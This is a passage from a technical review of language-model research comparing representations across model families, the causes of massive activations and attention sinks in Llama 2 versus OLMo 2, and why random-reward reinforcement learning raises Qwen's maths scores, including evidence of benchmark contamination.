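Two noisy measurements cannot agree perfectly, even if the things they measure are identical. Vicidomini therefore repeated the procedure on four samples of facts and checked how well each model's table agreed with itself across them. If models $A$ and $B$ have self-agreements $r_A$ and $r_B$, their expected agreement with each other is at most $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. Relative to this ceiling, agreement averaged 0.86 within families and 0.79 between them. Most of the arrangement is therefore common to all the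 families. There is also a modest family component, but the evidence for it comes largely from Qwen, which supplies ten of the 15 within-family pairs. The comparison covers only the kinds of fact that a model knows well enough, which for OLMo 2 1B meant 13 of the 33.

Vicidomini also tested whether distillation explains the agreement. It apparently does not, because OLMo 2 1B and TinyLlama, which had no teacher model, agreed with the other models more closely than Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2 did. But this is weak evidence against shared ancestry, because Llama and Gemma had different teachers, so distillation was unlikely to make them resemble each other. The test also doesn't rule out shared web text as an explanation.

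Comparisons of whole circuits need their own baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automatic methods to search for the attention heads and MLP blocks behind six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. Within a single model, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For that same method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered performance on the task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which are probably general-purpose.

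If this method finds similar addition circuits in Llama and OLMo, the resemblance may reflect the general-purpose blocks rather than addition. For the resemblance to count as evidence about addition, Llama's addition circuit should look more like OLMo's addition circuit than like OLMo's circuit for an unrelated task. Both searches must also use the same method and prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for different versions of the same task, such as versions with active and passive sentences. Even within a single model, the two circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs.

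### The dispute over convergence

How surprising agreement should be depends partly on a wider dispute about whether models become more alike as they grow. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. In Wilam's summary, it holds that growing models converge toward a shared representation of reality. The argument is that all models learn from descriptions of the same world, so as they predict better, they must capture more of its structure and have less room to differ.

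Several results show similarities between models. Wolfram and Schein found similar activations at similar depths in 24 models, Vicidomini found truth directions arranged alike in all 91 pairs of models, and the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data made more similar mistakes. Other results show differences, including neurons that fail to recur from one seed to the next, Wilam's 12-layer gap and Xu's disagreement over heads. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work on toy models in which networks learned different algorithms for the same task.

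Separating the claims resolves part of the dispute. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish whether networks contain the same information, whether they follow the same steps, and whether their individual components do the same job. Most of the evidence is consistent with models converging on the information but differing in the other two respects. Wilam reaches a similar conclusion from the two coding models. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect a truth direction in OLMo than a particular kind of attention head.

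The disagreement over why models become alike is harder to settle. They may do so because they represent the same world, or because they were trained on the same descriptions of it. Comparing existing model families doesn't separate these explanations well, since the more accurate models have usually also been trained on more of the same web text. A direct test would train two models on sets of documents with no common sources and check whether they still agree. This is possible with fully open pipelines, though expensive.

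Knowing what causes a mechanism is very important when trying to remove it by changing the training data, but hardly matters for predicting whether the next web-trained model will have it.

### Small open models and deployed ones

Most of these studies used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and critics object that such models are weak evidence about the much larger ones that companies deploy. Xu adds that if large models differ from one another as much as the 1B models did, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. Some effects also appear only in larger models. In the Pythia suite, the link between word frequency and accuracy appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

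Van der Wal and colleagues are more optimistic. Representations developed so similarly at all five of their model sizes that they consider small models a reliable guide to larger ones. Those sizes span a factor of about 30, up to 410 million parameters. Reaching 70 billion means extrapolating by another factor of 170, and Manek's results on Qwen 2.5, where the best layer changed irregularly between sizes, are a reason for caution.

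The objection is weaker for the largest fully open models. According to Ettinger and colleagues, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2 on the maths benchmark MATH, and Qwen3 32B scored 95.4. OLMo did worse than Qwen on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3. So if OLMo 3 32B lacks a mechanism, the reason is probably not just that the model is too weak, at least for mechanisms used in mathematics. But both models are far less capable than the best deployed ones.

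How much model size matters also depends on the claim. If a mechanism turns up in OLMo 1B, it doesn't require Llama's exact training recipe or 70 billion parameters. If it doesn't turn up, either the recipe or the size could explain its absence. The researcher can then repeat the test on OLMo 2 7B and 32B, which differ in size but have roughly the same recipe.

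## Why massive activations appear in Llama 2 and not in OLMo 2

Six factors could explain why researchers find a mechanism in Llama but not in OLMo. The table lists them in the order it usually makes sense to rule them out.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Faulty measurement | Run the same code on a model that has the mechanism, then vary the start token, number format and cut-off |
| The second model can't do the task | Measure its behaviour, and try a larger model from the same family |
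| Chance | Measure several seeds of one recipe or, failing that, other sizes of the same model |
| Architecture or tokenizer | Train two models that differ only in the suspected part |
| Training stage | Measure checkpoints from each stage, and compare equivalent stages |
| Training data | Retrain with the suspected data added or removed and everything else fixed |

The checks for measurement errors and lack of ability come first because either problem can make two models look different when they are not, and these checks take only hours and require no training. Chance comes next, since variation between seeds may explain the disagreement. Architecture comes before data partly because Meta publishes its models' architecture but not their training data. The other reason is that if OLMo's architecture prevents a mechanism, training OLMo on the right data will not produce it, and the researcher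 would wrongly conclude that the data doesn't matter.

The order can change. Measuring saved checkpoints takes much less compute than training new models, so where checkpoints exist, it is reasonable to look at the training stages first.

Llama 2 has massive activations and OLMo 2 does not, and researchers have since trained models to find out what causes the difference.

### What massive activations do

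In most language models, a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Mingjie Sun and three co-authors named them massive activations in 2024. By their definition, a model has them if its residual-stream values $h$ satisfy

$$\max|h| > 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max|h| \ge 1000 \cdot \text{median}|h|$$

Massive activations occur at a few token positions, usually the first token and sometimes a full stop or line break. They appear in the same few entries of the hidden-state vector whatever the text is about.

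Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in Llama 2 7B. The MLP in the second layer writes them into the residual stream in a single step. If $\tilde{h}$ is the normalized vector that the MLP receives, its output in one of the affected entries is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s^\top \tilde{h})^2$$

where $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so nothing happens to them. The first token is different because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and turns it toward $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary triggers a massive activation when placed first. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values persist until an MLP near the end of the network adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

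Leaving out a learned scale, Llama's normalization before each attention block computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Suppose a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 2,000. After normalization, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.03, so hardly anything remains of the original token. Every attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector at that position, and heads can learn to recognize it.

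Many heads do, and send much of their attention there. Such a position is an attention sink. Since a head's attention has to add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put it somewhere. If $C$ is the set of sink positions, $p_i$ the attention that a token pays to position $i$, and $v_i$ the vector the head reads there, the head's output for that token is

$$\sum_{i \in C} p_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin C} p_i v_i$$

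The sum over the sink positions is almost the same for every token, so it works like a fixed bias that the model adds regardless of the text.

### A survey of 18 models

The original evidence for this account came mainly from two sizes of Llama 2. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) extended it to 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. In one experiment, they set the massive activations to zero at the layer where these first appeared, then ran the remaining layers. In a second, they replaced the activations with their average over 100 other texts. The table shows the effect on perplexity for text from Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

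| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo 7B 0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | none found | none found |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean changes almost nothing, so their exact values carry no information about the text that the model relies on, as one would expect of a fixed bias.

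Setting massive activations to zero stops Llama 2 from working as a language model, but makes Gemma 2 9B only slightly worse and barely changes Phi-4. A model can therefore have massive activations without depending on them much, so a replication should test for both. Owen and colleagues found no property that clearly predicts which models depend on them, though they saw a weak tendency for the damage to be worst in models where the activations rise within a few layers, stay flat and then drop quickly.

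Another result complicates the bias account. If massive activations serve as a bias, giving each attention head its own bias should make them unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and co-authors found that it did in GPT-2, and Owen and colleagues confirmed this. But when Owen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the massive activations remained, with the largest at 1,416 without the added bias and 1,512 with it.

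OLMo 2 was the only one of the 18 models with no massive activations when the researchers ran it with its start token. This is surprising because OLMo 7B 0724, which Ai2 released four months earlier, degrades even more than Llama 2 when its massive activations are set to zero. Someone who had chosen the older OLMo as the second model would have reported that the finding replicated in a fully open model.

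### Measurement, ability and chance

Leaving out the start token, the marker that models usually see at the beginning of a text, can make a test miss massive activations. Many earlier tests left it out. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when they included the token. Gemma 7B did not work without it, and its perplexity rose from 6.40 to 311 million. OLMo 2 had no massive activations either way, and its perplexity was 5.76 with the start token and 5.73 without.

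Activations in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, about the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold, so Owen and colleagues had to run those models in 32-bit. Overflow can't explain why OLMo 2 lacks massive activations, because values too large for the format become infinite rather than disappearing.

The cut-off is a more serious concern, because a model whose largest value is 95 counts as having no massive activations even though it may have something very similar on a smaller scale. Anyone repeating the measurement on OLMo 2 should report the largest and median values at every layer, as well as whether the model meets the cut-off.

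Lack of ability does not explain why OLMo 2 has no massive activations. They appear during ordinary text prediction, which OLMo 2 does well. OLMo 2 7B averages 62.9 on the ten benchmarks that Walsh and colleagues report, compared with 54.1 for Llama 2 13B.

Chance is harder to exclude, because Ai2 did not release a version of OLMo 2 7B trained with a different seed. But the other 17 models in the survey all have massive activations, as do all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, so the seed is unlikely to explain the one exception. The 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 come from separate training runs, so measuring them would be a quick check.

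### What Ai2 changed

Walsh and colleagues list the differences between OLMo 2 and OLMo-0424, the April 2024 version. Owen and colleagues tested the July version, so using this list requires assuming that Ai2 didn't change the architecture between April and July.

| | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of attention and MLP | Inputs | Outputs |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm without learned parameters | RMSNorm |
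| Queries and keys | Clipped at 8 | Normalized (QK-norm) |
| Base of the rotary position encoding | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Starting weights | Smaller in later layers | Same spread in every layer |
| Weight decay on token embeddings | Yes | No |
| Penalty on large output scores (z-loss) | No | Yes |
| Smallest step-size divisor in the optimizer (AdamW's $\epsilon$) | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Tokenizer | Modified GPT-NeoX | Based on the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
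| Pretraining data | Earlier mix | New mix, 95% from the DCLM web collection, without long repeated sequences |
| Training compute at 7B | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations | $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations |

Any of these eleven changes could have removed the massive activations. Ai2 released one model without the changes and one with all of them, so comparing the two cannot show which change was responsible. These are only two of the 2,048 possible combinations of the eleven changes.

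Reversing the changes one at a time might not reveal the cause either, because the changes can interact. Walsh and colleagues found that moving the normalization and adding QK-norm each gave poor results alone. Together, the two changes reduced the frequency of sudden jumps in the training gradient, from a score of 0.108 to 0.069.

Knowing how massive activations form makes some of the changes better suspects than others. In Llama 2, nothing limits what an MLP can write, so it can add 2,000 to one entry in a single step. OLMo 2 normalizes the MLP's output first. For a vector with 4,096 entries, the largest value that can come out of this is

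$$|g_i|\sqrt{4096} = 64\,|g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the learned scale for that entry. With a scale near 1, an MLP could add at most 64, and only by writing nothing else to that token. This makes huge values harder to produce, but not impossible, because training can increase the scale and several layers can add to the same entry.

Massive activations would also be more harmful in OLMo 2. In Llama, the input normalization shrinks them before attention uses them. OLMo 2 normalizes the queries and keys but not the values, the vectors that attention copies from one position to another. An entry of 2,000 at the first token could therefore dominate a head's output, unless the head learned to ignore it. This argument rests only on the equations, and testing it would require a training run.

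### Training runs that change only the normalization

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. With Llama's usual input normalization, the largest activation was 3,818. When they normalized the outputs as well, it fell to 520. They then kept the output normalization but normalized only the queries and keys on the input side, an arrangement based on OLMo 3 and very close to OLMo 2's. This reduced the largest activation to 92, just below the cut-off of 100. Perplexity hardly changed across the three designs, at 10.1, 9.8 and 10.0.

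This is strong evidence that the normalization is enough to remove massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained only one model per arrangement, so they could not directly measure chance variation. But when they kept the usual normalization and varied the learning rate, weight decay, another optimizer setting or the amount of training, the largest activation stayed between 1,447 and 12,275, far above 92.

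OLMo 2's new data is also unlikely to explain its lack of massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained all their models on DCLM, the web collection that supplied 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining data, and their baseline model still had massive activations.

Published models help narrow down which part of the normalization matters, so this table combines them with the controlled runs. QK-norm is marked separately because some developers use it in addition to the usual input normalization.

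| Inputs normalized | Outputs normalized | QK-norm | Published models | Massive activations | Largest value in the controlled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B 0724 | Yes | 3,818 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Qwen3 8B and 14B | Yes | not trained |
| Yes | Yes | No | Gemma 2 | Yes | 520 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Gemma 3 | Yes, some above 65,536 | not trained |
| No | Yes | Yes | OLMo 2 7B | None found | 92 |

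QK-norm can't be sufficient to prevent massive activations, because Qwen3 uses it and still has them. Output normalization isn't sufficient either, because Gemma 3 uses both, and its activations are so large that they overflow the 16-bit format. The developer who investigated the overflow found that the output normalization was producing the excessive values. Unlike all the other models, OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the inputs to attention and the MLP.

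All 17 surveyed models with massive activations normalize those inputs. So although the models come from many developers, they provide little evidence about whether massive activations would appear in a model with a different design. Counting model families alone would have made massive activations look almost universal.

Training stage is also unlikely to explain the difference. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured Pythia checkpoints and found that massive activations had appeared by about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of OLMo 2 7B's training. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, doubling the training to 200 billion tokens halved the largest activation, from 3,818 to 1,848, but Llama 2 and the older OLMo trained for far longer than that and still have massive activations. Measuring OLMo 2's checkpoints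 could show whether it once had them and later lost them.

The controlled runs didn't test the tokenizer, z-loss or starting weights, so these other changes on Ai2's list might also be enough to remove massive activations. The most direct test would be to train a small model with Ai2's published code and data, with the input normalization put back. If the normalization is the cause, massive activations should return. Since they appeared early in Pythia, a run of several billion tokens might be long enough to see them.

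### Whether OLMo 2 does the same job another way

OLMo 2 could have attention sinks even without massive activations. In Trott's terms, OLMo 2 and Llama 2 would then correspond in function, though they would achieve that function differently.

Sun and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 46% of heads had a sink with Llama's usual normalization and 42% with the arrangement close to OLMo 2's. The second arrangement removed nearly all of the massive activations but made little difference to the sinks. In another run, they replaced normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately. The largest activation fell to 153, and the share of heads with a sink rose to 61%.

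QK-norm doesn't seem to remove sinks either. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained pairs of models with and without it, using the same data, data order and seed. In their 7B models, the first token received an average of 22.5% of attention without QK-norm and 21.1% with it on 32-token texts, and 3.9% and 4.2% on 512-token texts. Spreading attention evenly would give the first token 12.7% on the shorter texts and 1.3% on the longer ones, so both models clearly favoured it. Tao and colleagues didn't measure massive activations. They also kept the usual input normalization, so they tested only one part of OLMo 2's design.

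An experiment on Llama 3 8B appears to contradict all this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first-layer MLP's output at the start token, which prevented the massive activations from forming. In the affected layers, the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from 85–100% to zero. The sinks in this model therefore depend on massive activations.

The results are compatible because the experiments test different things. Llama 3 learned to build its sinks from massive activations, and it has no substitute when they are removed after training. A model that can't easily produce massive activations during training learns to build sinks in some other way. Removing a component from a trained model therefore doesn't show whether every model needs it. The same caution applies to the perplexity of 8,977 in Llama 2.

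Sun and colleagues also tested what sinks are for by giving each attention head a gate that could reduce its output depending on the current token. With these gates, only 6% of heads had a sink, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. This suggests that sinks mainly serve to reduce a head's output when that output wouldn't be useful. OLMo 2 has no such gate, so it probably still needs sinks.

Gemma 7B shows that a model can reach much the same state by a different route. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's residual vector, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the share of the total squared length lying along a single direction is at least

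$$\frac{c}{c+1}, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{M}{R}$$

If the squared length of the first token's vector is 99 times the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths, at least 99% of the total squared length lies along one direction. The vectors at that layer are then heavily compressed, which happens in the middle layers of many models.

Only the ratio $c$ matters here. Most models raise it by making the first token's vector much longer. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors are already long when they leave the embedding layer, and the model shortens all but the first. It lengthens the others again near the end. A researcher looking for a sudden jump in the length of the first token's vector, as in Llama, would miss this pattern. Setting Gemma 7B's massive activations to zero raises its perplexity to about $10^{24}$, so it depends on them even more than Llama 2 does.

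OLMo 2 could have a dominant first token without any activations that meet the usual definition of massive. If all 4,096 entries of that token's vector had a magnitude of 50, none would count as massive, but the vector would have a length of 3,200. If the entries of other tokens' vectors had a magnitude of 1, those vectors would have a length of 64. Measuring $c$ at every layer would show whether this happens, and measuring each head's attention would show whether OLMo 2 has sinks.

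To find out whether OLMo 2 relies on attention sinks, a researcher could block attention to the first token in both Llama 2 and OLMo 2 and compare how much perplexity rises. If it rises sharply in both, then both models rely on attention sinks, and only the use of massive activations to create them depends on the normalization.

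## Random-reward training in Qwen, Llama and OLMo

In 2025, Qwen became much better at mathematics after reinforcement learning with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo 2 did not, and researchers looked for the cause in Qwen's pretraining. A 2026 study of OLMo 2's checkpoints then showed that OLMo 2 sometimes improves with random rewards too, depending on the training stage and on chance. The order of checks given earlier puts both of these factors before training data.

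### Coin tosses as rewards

In RLVR, a program normally rewards correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this program with other reward rules, including a coin toss.

They used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

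where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. Four answers with the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have the advantages 1, −1, 1, −1. If the rewards come from coin tosses, a correct answer is as likely to be pushed down as up.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it gained.

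| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed result, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B gained little from random rewards or got worse. OLMo 2 did improve with correct rewards, so the training set-up worked. Many papers on RLVR had tested their methods only on Qwen, and Shao and colleagues advised checking such results on other model families.

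### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a maths question by writing a Python program and then writing what the program would print, without running it. Before random-reward training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. During training, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

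Another experiment tested whether writing code caused the improvement. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and OLMo 2 7B from 9.0% to 7.8%. OLMo 2 7B never wrote code unprompted. Its SFT version wrote code in 98% of answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of the answers without code, so writing code more often would have hurt its accuracy.

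Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code can't fully explain its gains from these rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed results stopped helping the model, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500.

Random rewards don't favour code, so some other part of training must. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Once the new probability exceeds the old one by 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it higher. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. In their main experiment, accuracy and code use rose with clipping but not without it. With other seeds, however, some of the runs without clipping improved and others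 got worse.

### Memorized answers in layers 18 to 20

Another suspicion was benchmark contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test questions and their answers. Shao and colleagues' results already hinted at this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data was collected, the rewards that didn't check correctness changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, at most little more than one question out of 30. However, AIME is also harder than MATH-500, which could also explain the small changes.

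Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave models only the beginning of a test question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B could often complete MATH-500 questions and answer them, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B could not. This is good evidence that the Qwen models had been trained on the questions.

Yan and colleagues then trained models with rewards for wrong answers and measured perplexity. In Qwen, perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell while perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. They conclude that training made Qwen better at retrieving stored answers and worse at modelling language in general.

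To find where the retrieval happens, they patched activations from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B into the untrained one, layer by layer, and counted how many of the newly correct answers this restored. Patching MLP activations restored many more answers than patching attention did. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They argue that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer, and that from layer 21 on, the trained model represents information differently to accommodate that answer, so its activations no longer fit the untrained model's remaining layers.

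Recovery was already high in earlier layers, so patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues' other evidence for the location comes from one question whose answer was 4, where they converted each layer's contribution into token probabilities. The MLP in layer 19 produced an early signal, and the one in layer 23 wrote the "4". In a run where the model answered 3, later MLPs still pushed toward 4, but the signal in layer 19 was weaker.

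They also reset the MLP weights in some layers of the trained model to their values before training. The table shows accuracy on the questions they classed as leaked, from MATH-500 and from MinervaMath, another maths benchmark.

| Weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 50% |
| After training | 98% | 88% |
| After training, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| After training, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
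| Only layers 18–22 keep their trained weights | no figure | 46% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the gains. But with trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored slightly below the untrained model on MinervaMath, so those weights were not enough by themselves.

A bigger problem is that Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This includes every question on which training helped for another reason, such as a switch to code. The group also seems noisy. It should contain only questions the untrained model had got wrong, but that model answered 78% of the group's MATH-500 questions correctly in the reset experiment.

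In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only on prompts that a probe had flagged as likely leaks. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. This supports memorization as the explanation for those 19 questions but doesn't show how the model answered the others. The probe flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, so the neurons weren't weakened on those questions and accuracy didn't change.

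Llama and OLMo 2 showed no comparable recovery when patched, but they had gained almost no accuracy from training, so patching had almost nothing to recover. Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because it improved a lot and could complete partial questions. Its patching results looked like those of Llama and OLMo 2, although some other measurements resembled those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A contaminated model can therefore improve without showing the drop at layer 21. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, so the finding carries over within the Qwen2.5-Math family.

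### The dispute over clipping and accuracy

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as the explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards several times, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

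They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because with random rewards the unclipped part pushes in opposite directions equally often and largely cancels out over many updates, while a small bias that always points the same way can add up.

Their own explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose $n_c$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct. Compared with correct rewards, the correct answers lose an expected total advantage (before dividing by $s$) of

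$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or two are correct, so it isn't always smaller for stronger models. The loss equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct answers, so random rewards remove the entire signal on average. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

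Chen and colleagues also found gains outside Qwen. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. Qwen is therefore not the only family that can gain from random rewards, but contamination could still explain the result. Chen and colleagues report that both the model's base, Llama 3.1 8B, and its teacher are contaminated on MATH-500, although Yan and colleagues had found no sign of this in the base.

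Part of the conflict may come from the prompt. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, where the checking program looks for it, and they write that Shao and colleagues left this instruction out. Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's official system prompt and that it includes the instruction. Either way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised its accuracy considerably. Part of a gain from random rewards may therefore only make up for a prompt that suited the model badly.

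### Three phases in OLMo 2

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 25 pretraining checkpoints and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, each with correct and with random rewards. Qwen's developers never released the checkpoints from before their final base model. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems from templates, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. Because these problems were created after OLMo 2 was trained, it can't have memorized their answers, though it may have seen many similar problems.

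Mao and colleagues distinguish three phases, and one checkpoint illustrates each here. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over four runs for correct rewards and eight for random rewards.

| Phase | Checkpoint | Accuracy at the start | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
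| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Checkpoints with the same starting accuracy can respond differently to reward training. OLMo 2 scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one.

Random-reward training improved accuracy inconsistently in the autodidactic phase. The gain of 26.8 points came from four runs that ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four ended at 17.5% or lower. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and average accuracy fell at four. Still, 15 of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints.

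These results help explain why OLMo 2 seemed not to respond in 2025. The last checkpoint, taken after 50 billion tokens of mid-training, is the closest to the released base model. Only three of 32 random-reward runs from that checkpoint gained more than 10 points, and 15 fell to 5% or below. Someone who trained it once would have had about a 90% chance of missing the effect.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, however. Shao and colleagues trained the released model, whose weights are an average of several mid-training runs, and tested it on competition problems. Group size may also matter. Chen and colleagues, who copied most of Shao and colleagues' settings, used groups of 16 answers, while Mao and colleagues used four. In a small side experiment by Mao and colleagues, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, compared with none of 15 runs with groups of eight.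 A larger, earlier search found almost no difference between the two sizes.

Contamination may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5 improved on newly generated arithmetic problems with correct rewards but not with random ones. The OLMo 2 results do show that random rewards can raise a model's score without memorized test answers.

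### Identical answers and rewards for two checkpoints

A more accurate model writes more correct answers, so random rewards reinforce correct answers more often. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same material, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint first wrote four answers to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers, using the same coin tosses to decide the rewards. They repeated this 16 times.

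Two programs scored the results. The main one looked for the final answer anywhere in the output. The other stopped reading if the model began a new question of its own. The last two columns give average accuracy before and after training.

| Answers written by | Learner | Average gain | Best final score | Main scoring | Stopping at a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.6 | 9.5% | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
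| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0% | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0% | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average regardless of which answers it learned from. Both learners had the same number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference in their gains. This weakens but doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' account, because their argument concerns models that learn from their own new answers throughout training. The experiment also used no clipping, so random rewards can produce large gains without clipping.

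The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Of six comparisons that Mao and colleagues planned in advance, one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, the mid-training and end-of-pretraining checkpoints both learned from the latter's answers, and the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down. None of the comparisons established that the mid-training checkpoint improved more often or by a larger amount.

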